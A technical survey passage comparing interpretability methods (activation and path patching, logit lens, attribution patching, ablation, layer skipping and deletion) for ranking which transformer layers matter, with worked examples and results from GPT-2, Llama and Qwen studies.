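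Many searches begin by patching the direct path from each component to the logits. Ranking layers by these direct effects again favors late layers, because a direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later components. A component in the last layer has no later components to work through, so its direct effect equals its total effect.

Heads that write at positions before the last have a direct effect of exactly zero, because their output can reach the prediction only through later attention heads, which path patching freezes. In GPT-2 small, this applies to the heads that detect the repeated name, which write at its second mention. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 write at the final position and could affect the logits directly, but most of their effect goes through the queries of later heads. Accordingly, Wang and colleagues found large direct effects for only a few heads,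 all in layers 9 to 11.

Ranking layers by direct effect still favors the last steps of a computation over the steps they depend on. This bias is milder than that of residual stream patching, because a layer that does nothing gets a direct effect of zero however late it comes. Continuing the search backward from each receiver largely corrects the bias.

An automated search can reintroduce the bias toward late layers through its cutoffs. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) keeps a head only if its effect differs from the average by a set number of standard deviations, and it sets a higher cutoff for earlier layers to favor connections between nearby components. In GPT-2 small, its formula adds 0.58 standard deviations to the cutoff at layer 1 and 0.17 at layer 12. If an early head and a late head have the same effect, the search may therefore keep only the late one.

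### Too many paths, and more than one way to draw them

Each component that a path can either pass through or skip doubles the number of paths, so two layers give four. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which give $2^{24}$ paths, or about 17 million. If we count the 12 heads in each attention layer separately, there are $26^{12}$, or roughly 95 quadrillion, even before distinguishing between token positions. Nobody can test all of these, so every practical method leaves most of them out.

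*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) searches backward from the logits and extends a path only while its effect stays above a threshold. Unlike methods that patch a single connection, it isolates one complete path from the input to the output. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, it found 97.5% of the components in the circuit from Wang and colleagues, but only 47.6% of the connections. On a public benchmark for the same task, it scored 2.24 with GPT-2 small, close to the best result of 2.30. With the larger Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.35, barely above the 0.28 for random circuits. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search covers too few paths in bigger models. The search also assumes that extending a path can't increase its effect, so it can miss paths whose effects cancel out near the logits.

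Andersen and colleagues save time by discarding some heads before path patching. They score each head by the size of its weights and activations, and again by how much its activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, then keep the heads that score high on either measure. Across four models and five tasks, this removed 56% of the heads on average and cut search time by 60% to 93%. The resulting circuits kept 70% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76% for a full search.

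The faster search can miss many heads, but some of the heads it misses aren't needed. In GPT-2 Large, it found only 34% of the heads that the full search found for choosing between "he" and "she". Yet its 23 heads kept 80% of the logit difference, while the full search's 73 heads kept 74%. On the John and Mary task in the same model, it found 48% of the heads, and these kept 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the full search. Gradient-based approximations can be even faster.

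Results also depend on what the researcher counts as a component. Wang and colleagues let MLP layers recompute, so a path they call direct may pass through any number of MLP layers. If layer 3 in the four-layer example were an MLP layer, their method would count it as part of the connection and give layer 2 a direct effect of 100%. Treating layer 3 as a separate component gives 75%. Both numbers are correct under different definitions of "direct", so direct effects from two studies are comparable only if the studies freeze the same kinds of components.

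## Do logit-based and gradient-based attribution methods share the bias?

Logit-based and gradient-based methods share the bias when they score the accumulated residual stream, because the stream after a late layer contains the answer no matter which layer wrote it. This includes the logit lens and gradient methods applied to the stream. Methods that score only what a layer writes assign a score of zero to a layer that adds nothing. But the simplest of these, direct logit attribution, misses contributions that reach the answer through later layers.

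### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's readout to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_{l,T})$$

The logit lens needs one run on one prompt, without a corrupted prompt. After the last layer, its formula is the model's own readout, so the lens always ends at the model's actual output, much as a recovery curve always ends at 1. An idle layer leaves the stream unchanged, so it gets the same reading as the layer before it. If we ranked layers by how clearly the lens shows the answer, idle layers at the end would tie with the layer that finished writing the answer to the stream.

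The reading can also peak before the last layers. In the family stories of Curth and colleagues, the lens began to produce family words with high probability about two-thirds of the way through every model, and that probability dipped in the last layers of almost all of them. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning on stories with ten relations, where the lens gave the right answer for up to 50% of stories at intermediate layers but for only 10% at the final layer. The top token at the final layer was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they did not use the chat format the model was trained on.

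The lens and stream patching can place the answer at different layers. In the John and Mary task, copying in a clean state after layer 8 can restore the answer because the heads in layers 9 and 10 still run and write the name. The lens skips those heads, so it should show little of the answer until they have written it.

The tuned lens narrows this gap by training a separate linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It still scores the accumulated residual stream, so it has the same bias.

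### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the readout to one layer's output instead of the whole stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive it for models that normalise the final stream by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, $\sigma$. Let $u$ be the direction in the stream that raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John", with the normalisation's fixed weights included. The logit difference is then $u \cdot h_{L,T} / \sigma$. Since the final stream is a sum, we can split it up:

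$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{u \cdot h_{0,T}}{\sigma} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{u \cdot (a_k + m_k)}{\sigma}$$

Each term in the sum is one layer's attribution. (GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean, which is linear, and adds a constant.) The calculation takes one run of the model and one dot product per layer. The terms are also the increments of the logit lens if the lens uses the final $\sigma$ at every layer.

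The split requires holding $\sigma$ fixed, because $\sigma$ depends on every layer's output and changing one layer would otherwise rescale all the other terms. With $\sigma$ fixed at its value from the original run, replacing $a_k$ with another vector $\tilde{a}_k$ changes the logit difference by exactly $u \cdot (\tilde{a}_k - a_k)/\sigma$, which is the layer's direct effect.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this simplification introduces. They subtracted each attention head's output from GPT-2 small's final stream, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. Over 1,000 passages, the average error was 49% of the average true direct effect. The error was zero in a version of GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation.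 Small differences between two layers' attributions may therefore not mean much in an ordinary model.

Because the method uses only one prompt, its attributions include effects unrelated to the question under study. Nanda notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" on every prompt of this type, when the total difference is only about 3. Subtracting the attributions on the corrupted prompt from those on the clean prompt removes such constants, and is equivalent to path patching from each layer directly to the logits.

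Rankings based on these attributions, like all rankings by direct effect, give an idle layer a score of zero but still favor the last steps of a computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that such rankings cannot find components that contribute only through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that direct effects disagree with the effects of ablation in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

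### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates what a patch would do without carrying it out. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an internal vector $x$ shows how fast the output changes as each number in $x$ changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient from the corrupted run by the full clean-corrupted difference gives

$$\hat{E}(x) = (x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_x \mathrm{LD}$$

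The formula approximates the rest of the model as linear and uses the slope to extrapolate to the clean value. Computing it for every vector in the network takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for all attention heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

A layer ranking hardly needs this speed, because an exact sweep of the final position in GPT-2 XL takes only 48 patched runs. The speed matters for heads and neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

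Whether attribution patching shares the bias depends on the vector $x$ it is applied to, not on its use of the gradient. If $x$ is the residual stream at the final position after layer $l$, the result approximates the recovery curve, including its high values at idle late layers. If $x$ is a layer's own output, the result approximates layer-output patching, which gives an idle layer a score of zero.

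In GPT-2 small, Nanda compared gradient-based estimates with exact patching on the John and Mary task. The estimates were bad for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer's output, but good for individual heads and all other layer outputs. Nanda's explanation is that a straight-line estimate works best for changes that are small relative to the rest of the stream. Replacing the whole stream is the largest possible change at one position. The first MLP layer adds its output when the stream contains little else, and in GPT-2 small it acts much like an extension of the embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model's output to change in a straight line between one token's vector and another's.

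### Why normalisation spoils the endpoint

The residual stream after the last layer should be the easiest to estimate, since only the normalisation and a linear readout remain. Nanda expected estimates near the last layer to be almost perfect and was surprised that they weren't.

A short calculation shows the problem. Suppose the clean and corrupted final vectors have the same length, so that we can set it to 1 and write the logit difference as $u \cdot h / |h|$. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Normalisation ignores changes in length, so the gradient at the corrupted vector is zero along that vector. Multiplying it by the clean-corrupted difference gives

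$$\hat{E} = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - c \, \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The true change doesn't depend on $c$. If the two logit differences are equal and opposite, as they nearly are for the John and Mary pair, the estimated recovery is $(1 + c)/2$. With $c = 0.6$, the estimate is 80%, whereas exact patching gives 100% in any model. The usual check that recovery after the last layer equals 100% therefore doesn't work for attribution patching.

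Treating the normalisation factor as a constant during the backward pass fixes this example completely. Nanda suggests this fix, and Kramár and colleagues worked out when it should help. In a model that is only a normalisation step, it reduces the error when the two vectors have the same length, and generally when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees, but it often increases the error when the vectors are close together. Kramár and colleagues expect it to help with residual streams but did not test it on a language model.

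Normalisation is not the main source of error in the middle of the network. Baroni and colleagues estimated the effects of patching the stream before each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks, using 480 prompts of the John and Mary type, and compared the estimates with exact patching. The estimates were no more accurate for a version of the model without normalisation than for a normally fine-tuned one, with an average improvement of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They conclude that the error comes from other nonlinear steps, which would include the attention weights and the MLP layers. They did not test patches after the last block, where the estimate must be exact in the version without normalisation because its logits are a linear function of the stream.

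### Effects that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues studied two ways attribution patching can miss an important component and developed a variant, AtP\*, that addresses both. Their formula is for copying corrupted values into the clean run, so they take the gradient on the clean prompt.

One problem is that attention weights saturate, meaning they barely respond to small changes in the underlying score when they are near 0 or 1. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.99 on a name, and the corrupted query lowers the score by 10. The weight falls to about 0.005. But the slope at 0.99 is only 0.0099, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.1, a tenth of the true change. AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

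The other problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If a 10% error turns −9 into −9.9, the estimate is 0.1, again a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer responsible for the cancellation reveals the component's effect. This correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to vary by prompt.

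AtP\* found important components more reliably in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The tests covered neurons and parts of attention heads. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching for whole layers or streams, which they didn't test. They also found that AtP\* looked notably worse on the John and Mary task when clean values were patched into the corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Neither correction affects the bias toward late layers, because even a perfect estimate of a stream patch would give the last layer the maximum score if that layer did nothing.

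### Integrated gradients give every layer the same total

Attribution patching measures the slope only at the starting point. Integrated gradients instead average the slope over the whole straight line from the corrupted value to the clean one. Let $F(x)$ be the logit difference when a chosen state takes the value $x$ and the rest of the corrupted run continues from there. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(x^{\text{corrupted}} + \alpha (x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corrupted}})\big)\, d\alpha$$

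By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals $F(x^{\text{clean}}) - F(x^{\text{corrupted}})$, the change that patching would produce. The attributions of all the numbers in $x$ add up to the full effect of replacing $x$, a property called completeness.

Completeness makes the method useless for ranking layers by their totals. If $x$ is the residual stream at every position in one layer, the attributions sum to $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$ at every depth, which gives the same flat curve as patching all positions. If $x$ is only the stream at the final position, the total equals the exact effect of patching that position, so it reproduces the recovery curve and its bias. Approximating either total also takes several gradient calculations, while one patched run gives it exactly. The method is useful for dividing a layer's total among its positions or neurons.

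The four-layer model from the path patching discussion shows how much the choice of method matters. Layer 2 writes 6 of the 8 points, layer 3 amplifies the score by a third, and layers 1 and 4 do nothing. The model has no normalisation, so attribution patching at the final position is exact.

| Layer | Logit lens | Direct logit attribution | Attribution patching, stream | Attribution patching, layer's output | Integrated gradients, full state |
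|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The direct logit attributions add up to 100% across layers, so a larger share for one layer means a smaller share for the others. Integrated gradients instead add up to 100% within each layer.

### Edge attribution

Edge attribution patching is the gradient version of path patching. It estimates the effect of the connection from a sender to a receiver by multiplying the clean-corrupted difference in the sender's output by the gradient with respect to the receiver's input, counting only effects that pass through that receiver. After the usual three passes, each pair of components requires only one dot product. Nanda tried this on GPT-2 small and recovered some of the key connections in the John and Mary circuit, such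 as the influence of heads in layers 7 and 8 on the queries of head 9.9.

An idle layer has no important connections, so this method avoids the bias of stream patching. But ranking layers by their connections requires choosing which connections to count for each layer. A layer can receive connections from every earlier layer and send them to every later one, so counting the important connections it receives would tend to favor late layers, and counting those it sends would tend to favor early ones.

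*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on the benchmark that Brunello and colleagues later used for their path search. Each method scores a model's connections. The benchmark keeps only the top-scoring ones, at sizes from 0.1% of the network upward, and replaces the values of the rest with values from another prompt. The table shows the average distance between the reduced model's preference for the right answer and the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match.

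| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Edge attribution, integrated over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution, integrated over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

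One integrated version moves the input embeddings step by step from one prompt's values to the other's, and the second does the same with the internal activations. Mueller and colleagues used five steps. Moving the activations takes more compute because each layer needs its own set of steps. Moving the inputs performed best on average across the benchmark, but it is not exactly complete at intermediate layers, because activations there don't change in a straight line when the embeddings do.

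Exact edge patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that testing each edge alone may not predict the effect of changing many together. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, exact edge patching scored 0.28 at identifying the right edges, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.73 for edge attribution, where 1 is perfect. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a gradient method agrees with exact patching, and the benchmark compares circuits rather than layer rankings.

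Later entries improved on these results by combining methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team averaged three kinds of edge attribution with a trained method for pruning edges. On a companion measure that rewards components which help the right answer, the combination scored 2.43 for GPT-2 small, versus 2.30 for exact edge patching. Another team did well by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts.

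### Attribution graphs

Since 2025, researchers have also used gradients to draw attribution graphs, which trace a single answer back through thousands of small features. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes the approach as combining cross-layer transcoders with backward tracing to produce partial maps of a model. A transcoder is trained to replace an MLP layer and splits the layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can read the residual stream at one layer and write to several later layers.

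Any layer ranking made by adding up a graph's attributions describes the substitute model, which may not divide the work among layers as the original model does. Suppose the original model strengthens an answer gradually in MLP layers 10 to 14. In the substitute model, a single feature that reads at layer 10 can supply all five layers' contributions, so the graph may show one step at layer 10 instead of five separate steps.

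### Agreement with exact patching across layers

Few studies check whether gradient methods rank whole layers in the same order as exact patching, and their results vary greatly by model. Wulff and Cangelosi made one of the most direct comparisons, on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the attention output of selected layers. The rank correlation between gradient-estimated and exact effects was 0.97 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.10 in $\pi_{0.5}$, a value statistically indistinguishable from zero.

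Instructions with reversed directions caused some of the disagreement in $\pi_{0.5}$. For these instructions, the estimates at several layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching found strongly negative effects. Excluding them raised the rank correlation to 0.25, which is still too weak for a useful ranking. Both correlations pool layers with different kinds of instruction changes, so they don't measure agreement on layer order alone.

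MLP layers in language models can be just as difficult. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between attribution patching and exact patching of MLP outputs on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Large. A single badly estimated layer, such as the first MLP layer, could lower the correlation a great deal even if the other estimates were good, so this result may be closer to Nanda's for GPT-2 small than it looks. The paper's method, also called RelP, replaces the ordinary gradient with coefficients from rules designed to pass the output's score back through the layers with less noise. It raised the correlation to 0.956 and, like attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

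*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a theory of when attribution patching has large errors. The method keeps only the linear part of the model's response, so its error should be largest where the next term, which depends on how the slope changes, dominates. The theory predicts a large error for the John and Mary task in Pythia-410M and a small one for the same task in GPT-2. The simplest way to estimate the missing term takes two backward passes per head and prompt instead of one. For a ranking of a few dozen layers, running the exact patches avoids the problem.

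## Which layers matter when they are removed, edited or steered?

Removing layers one at a time gives nearly the reverse of the ranking from residual stream patching. The first few layers usually matter most, and removing any single later layer barely changes many benchmark scores. But removal is also biased, because later layers can compensate for a missing one and because the measured damage depends on how researchers score the output. A high patching score is also a poor guide to where to edit a fact or steer a model.

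### Later layers make up for a missing one

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts to score every attention and MLP layer of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. The first score was the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. The second was its total effect, measured by ablation. They replaced the layer's output at the final position with its output on other prompts, recomputed all later layers, and measured how far the logit fell.

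For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect implied. The expected result was at least as much damage, since ablation also removes something that later layers may need. Early layers were an exception, with large total effects but almost no direct effects, because they work through later layers. Very late layers had only direct effects, since few layers follow them.

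At middle depths, the gap arose because later layers changed their outputs. For example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers call the compensation by another attention layer the Hydra effect, and the broader term for such compensation is self-repair.

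Suppose a middle layer adds 2 to the answer's logit and the last layer adds 1. If later layers make up for 70% of the loss when the middle layer is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.6. Ablating the last layer lowers it by the full 1, because no later layer can compensate. Ablation would rank the last layer higher, although that layer adds half as much to the logit. So ablation can still favor layers near the output, even though it gives a score of zero to layers that do nothing.

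Whether ablation understates a layer's importance depends on how the rest of the model compensates for its removal. In a made-up example, layer A adds 10 points to the answer's logit, and the output of a later layer B changes when A is removed.

| Response of B | Logit with A | Logit without A | A's direct effect | Drop from ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over A's work | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 10 | 3 |
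| Stops suppressing the answer | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 | 3 |

If B takes over A's role, ablation understates what A does in the intact model. If B only stops suppressing the answer, the drop of 3 is the answer's entire logit, and A's direct effect overstates its net contribution. We can't tell these cases apart from either score.

McGrath and colleagues could distinguish them because they also measured the direct effects of later layers before and after each ablation. Attention layers contributed more to the response when early layers were ablated. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less. The response was also most predictable at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response across prompts. The 92% measures predictability, not the share of the logit that later layers restored.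 At every layer after 13, the response made up for only part of the loss on average.

Wang and colleagues had already seen that when some attention heads in GPT-2 small are removed, others compensate. They suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

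### Normalisation hides some of the damage

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and when only a single attention head is ablated. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the correct logit rose after the ablation.

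Some of this repair doesn't involve later layers at all. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers of a block run side by side, so no layer reads the output of a head in the last block. Yet ablating such a head can still do less damage than its direct effect implies. The reason is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a scale $S$ that depends on its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the scale falls to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. With $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ for the change in the head's direct effect,

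$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of that, and the scale falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text lowered the scale on 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero lowered it on all of them. Setting a helpful head's output to zero can even raise the correct token's logit.

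Normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication. (Elsewhere the paper gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount.)

How much this affects a ranking depends on the metric. The restored amount is proportional to the score, so the same change in scale restores only 0.06 when the score is a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 15. The scale multiplies all logits equally and can't change which token has the highest logit, so tests of the model's top answer largely avoid the problem. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation or using path patching.

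Self-repair is probably a minor problem when a researcher only needs to separate important heads from unimportant ones, since a few heads have far larger effects than the rest. It is a bigger problem for ranking layers, because the amount of repair differs from layer to layer and can change the ranking.

### What happens when a model skips a layer

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, mostly on ten grade-school math problems. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream. This ratio stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The stream grows quickly with depth, faster than the layers' outputs do.

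A layer with a small output can still matter a lot, because a short vector that points toward the answer can change the prediction more than a long one in a direction the readout doesn't use. Csordás and colleagues therefore also skipped layers one at a time, passing the residual stream on unchanged, and measured the downstream effects.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added to the residual stream, and skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect. But nearly all layers seemed to matter for the prediction at the current token. To test the effect on future tokens, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and looked at the positions after it. Skipping a layer in the second half then had barely any effect, except for a few layers near the very top.

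The paper concludes that layers in the second half mostly make separate adjustments to the current prediction and don't produce results that later tokens reuse. Its abstract is easy to misread on this point because it says that skipping these layers has a much smaller effect on "output predictions", without adding that this applies to future tokens.

The future-token test has a built-in bias in the opposite direction from residual stream patching. The last layer's output at one position cannot reach later positions, so this layer must score zero however much it contributes to the prediction at its own position. It is more informative that the effect fades around the middle of the model, because about 40 later layers could still have used the skipped layer's output.

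The researchers recorded the largest effect on later layers across tokens and prompts rather than the average, because some late layers might be needed only rarely. A layer that matters for a single token can therefore look as important as one that matters for every token.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for long reasoning. It also reports that layers in the second half have less influence on the final output. But the procedure skips a layer only up to a sampled position and measures the effect on later tokens, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that late layers matter for the current token.

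Hu and colleagues also estimated where each model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. The estimate depended heavily on the measure. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on grade-school math, the change came 73% of the way through the model when they looked for where layers begin to strengthen what is already in the stream. It came at 91% or 94% when they compared logit lens readings with the final output. For a small reasoning model, one of the lens measures put the change at 7% on the same math problems, but at 75% and 89% on two other tests. They acknowledge that the lens measures are unstable.

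Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found that harder problems use more layers. Curth and colleagues partly disagree, because in several of the largest models they tested, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens began to show the right family relation several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The stories Curth and colleagues used have one-token answers, whereas the other two studies average over many answer tokens, which could hide a difference that appears only at the few difficult tokens.

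The pattern also extends beyond text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in models trained on protein sequences, skipping early layers usually changes later layers much more than skipping late ones does. ESM3 was a partial exception, because skipping layers in its first half also tended to have small effects.

### Deleting layers for a whole test

Researchers can also delete a layer at every position and see how the model does on a benchmark. In Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, this experiment accompanies a ranking by Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each attention or MLP layer is a player, and the result $v(S)$ is the model's accuracy when only the layers in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ layers in the full set $N$, layer $i$ receives

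$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A layer's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the layers could be added. In principle, this solves the redundancy problem, because two layers that can each supply the answer alone split the credit equally instead of both looking useless.

Computing exact Shapley values for Llama 3 8B is infeasible because its 64 attention and MLP layers have $2^{64}$ subsets. Zhang and colleagues removed at most four adjacent layers at a time, assuming that nearby layers interact most. But four adjacent layers span only two blocks, which would exclude the compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed between attention layers 18 and 20. The estimates may therefore miss much of the redundancy that Shapley values are useful for capturing.

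In all three models tested, the three highest-scoring layers are in the first four blocks and account for 29% to 38% of the total score, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Share of top three layers | Average accuracy drop from deleting one of them | Average drop from deleting any other layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

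Deleting one of the highest-ranked layers in a Llama model usually reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these layers process the embeddings into a form that every later layer depends on. That makes them essential to almost any task, but it doesn't mean they compute the answer to a particular question. The ranking of the remaining layers probably means little, since deleting any one of them lowers accuracy so little.

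The effect of deleting a layer can depend on how the model is scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same general knowledge test in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, scores fell mainly when the earliest layers were deleted. When the model had to generate its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

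Qwen3-8B's accuracy on grade-school math fell most when certain scattered layers were deleted, including 6, 23 and 35 (the last layer). The worst of these deletions lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Even removing some single heads from layer 35 lowered it by about 60 points, while removing most of the layer's other heads had little or no effect.

Song and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that reasoning relies on deeper layers. The results could also arise because errors accumulate in long answers. If deleting a layer creates a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a one-token answer has a 99% chance of avoiding such a mistake, but a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance. A layer can therefore look far more important when the model has to generate a long answer, even if the layer makes the same small contribution at every token.

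### The rankings side by side

These methods rank layers differently because they measure different things. The models and tasks also differ, so the table compares general patterns rather than exact positions.

| Method | Question it answers | Layers that rank high |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream patching at the final position | Is the state after this layer enough to restore the answer? | Layers near the output, even idle ones |
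| Direct effect | How much of the answer does this layer write itself? | Later layers; early ones score almost zero |
| Ablation at the final position | How much does the answer lose after later layers respond? | Early layers; self-repair lowers the scores of middle ones |
| Size of the layer's output | How much does this layer change the stream? | The first half and the last few layers |
| Skipping, effect on later layers | How much do later layers depend on this one? | The first half |
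| Skipping, effect on the current token | Does this token's prediction need the layer? | Nearly all layers |
| Skipping, effect on future tokens | Do later tokens use what this layer wrote? | The first half |
| Deletion, scored by answer probabilities | Can the model still pick the right option? | The first few layers |
| Deletion, scored by generated answers | Can the model still write a correct answer? | Scattered layers, sometimes including the last |
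| Estimated Shapley value | What does the layer contribute on average as its neighbors come and go? | The first few layers |

A layer that writes nothing scores zero under every method in the table except residual stream patching, which can give it a high score.

### Does a high score mark a good layer to edit?

Model editing changes a network's weights so that it gives a new answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. It seems natural to edit the layer where tracing locates the old fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used tracing this way to choose the single MLP layer that its method, ROME, edits.

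In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the clean outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token. They then edited the fact at various layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible increase.

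At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Those two percentages are less striking given that ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. It never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the researchers edited the model to recover a fact from a prompt with a noisy subject, a task that closely matches the tracing experiment.

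ROME probably fails at the last layer because it targets its edit at the last token of the subject, and the last MLP layer's output at that token can't reach the final position.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model's states carry a fact, but not where changing the weights can override it. Tracing effects often peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, yet edits within that range still worked. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so.

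The experiment traced MLP outputs, so it doesn't directly test rankings from residual stream patching. But those rankings are even less likely to predict editing success, because each layer's score includes the effect of everything that earlier layers wrote.

### Steering early and late layers

Steering changes a model's behavior by altering its internal state without changing its weights. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" or "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model. They showed the model ten sentences, added a vector at the tokens of one, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Accuracy reached 88% when they added the vector at layer 2, compared with 10% for random guessing. When they added it at layer 11 or later, accuracy was at or below chance.

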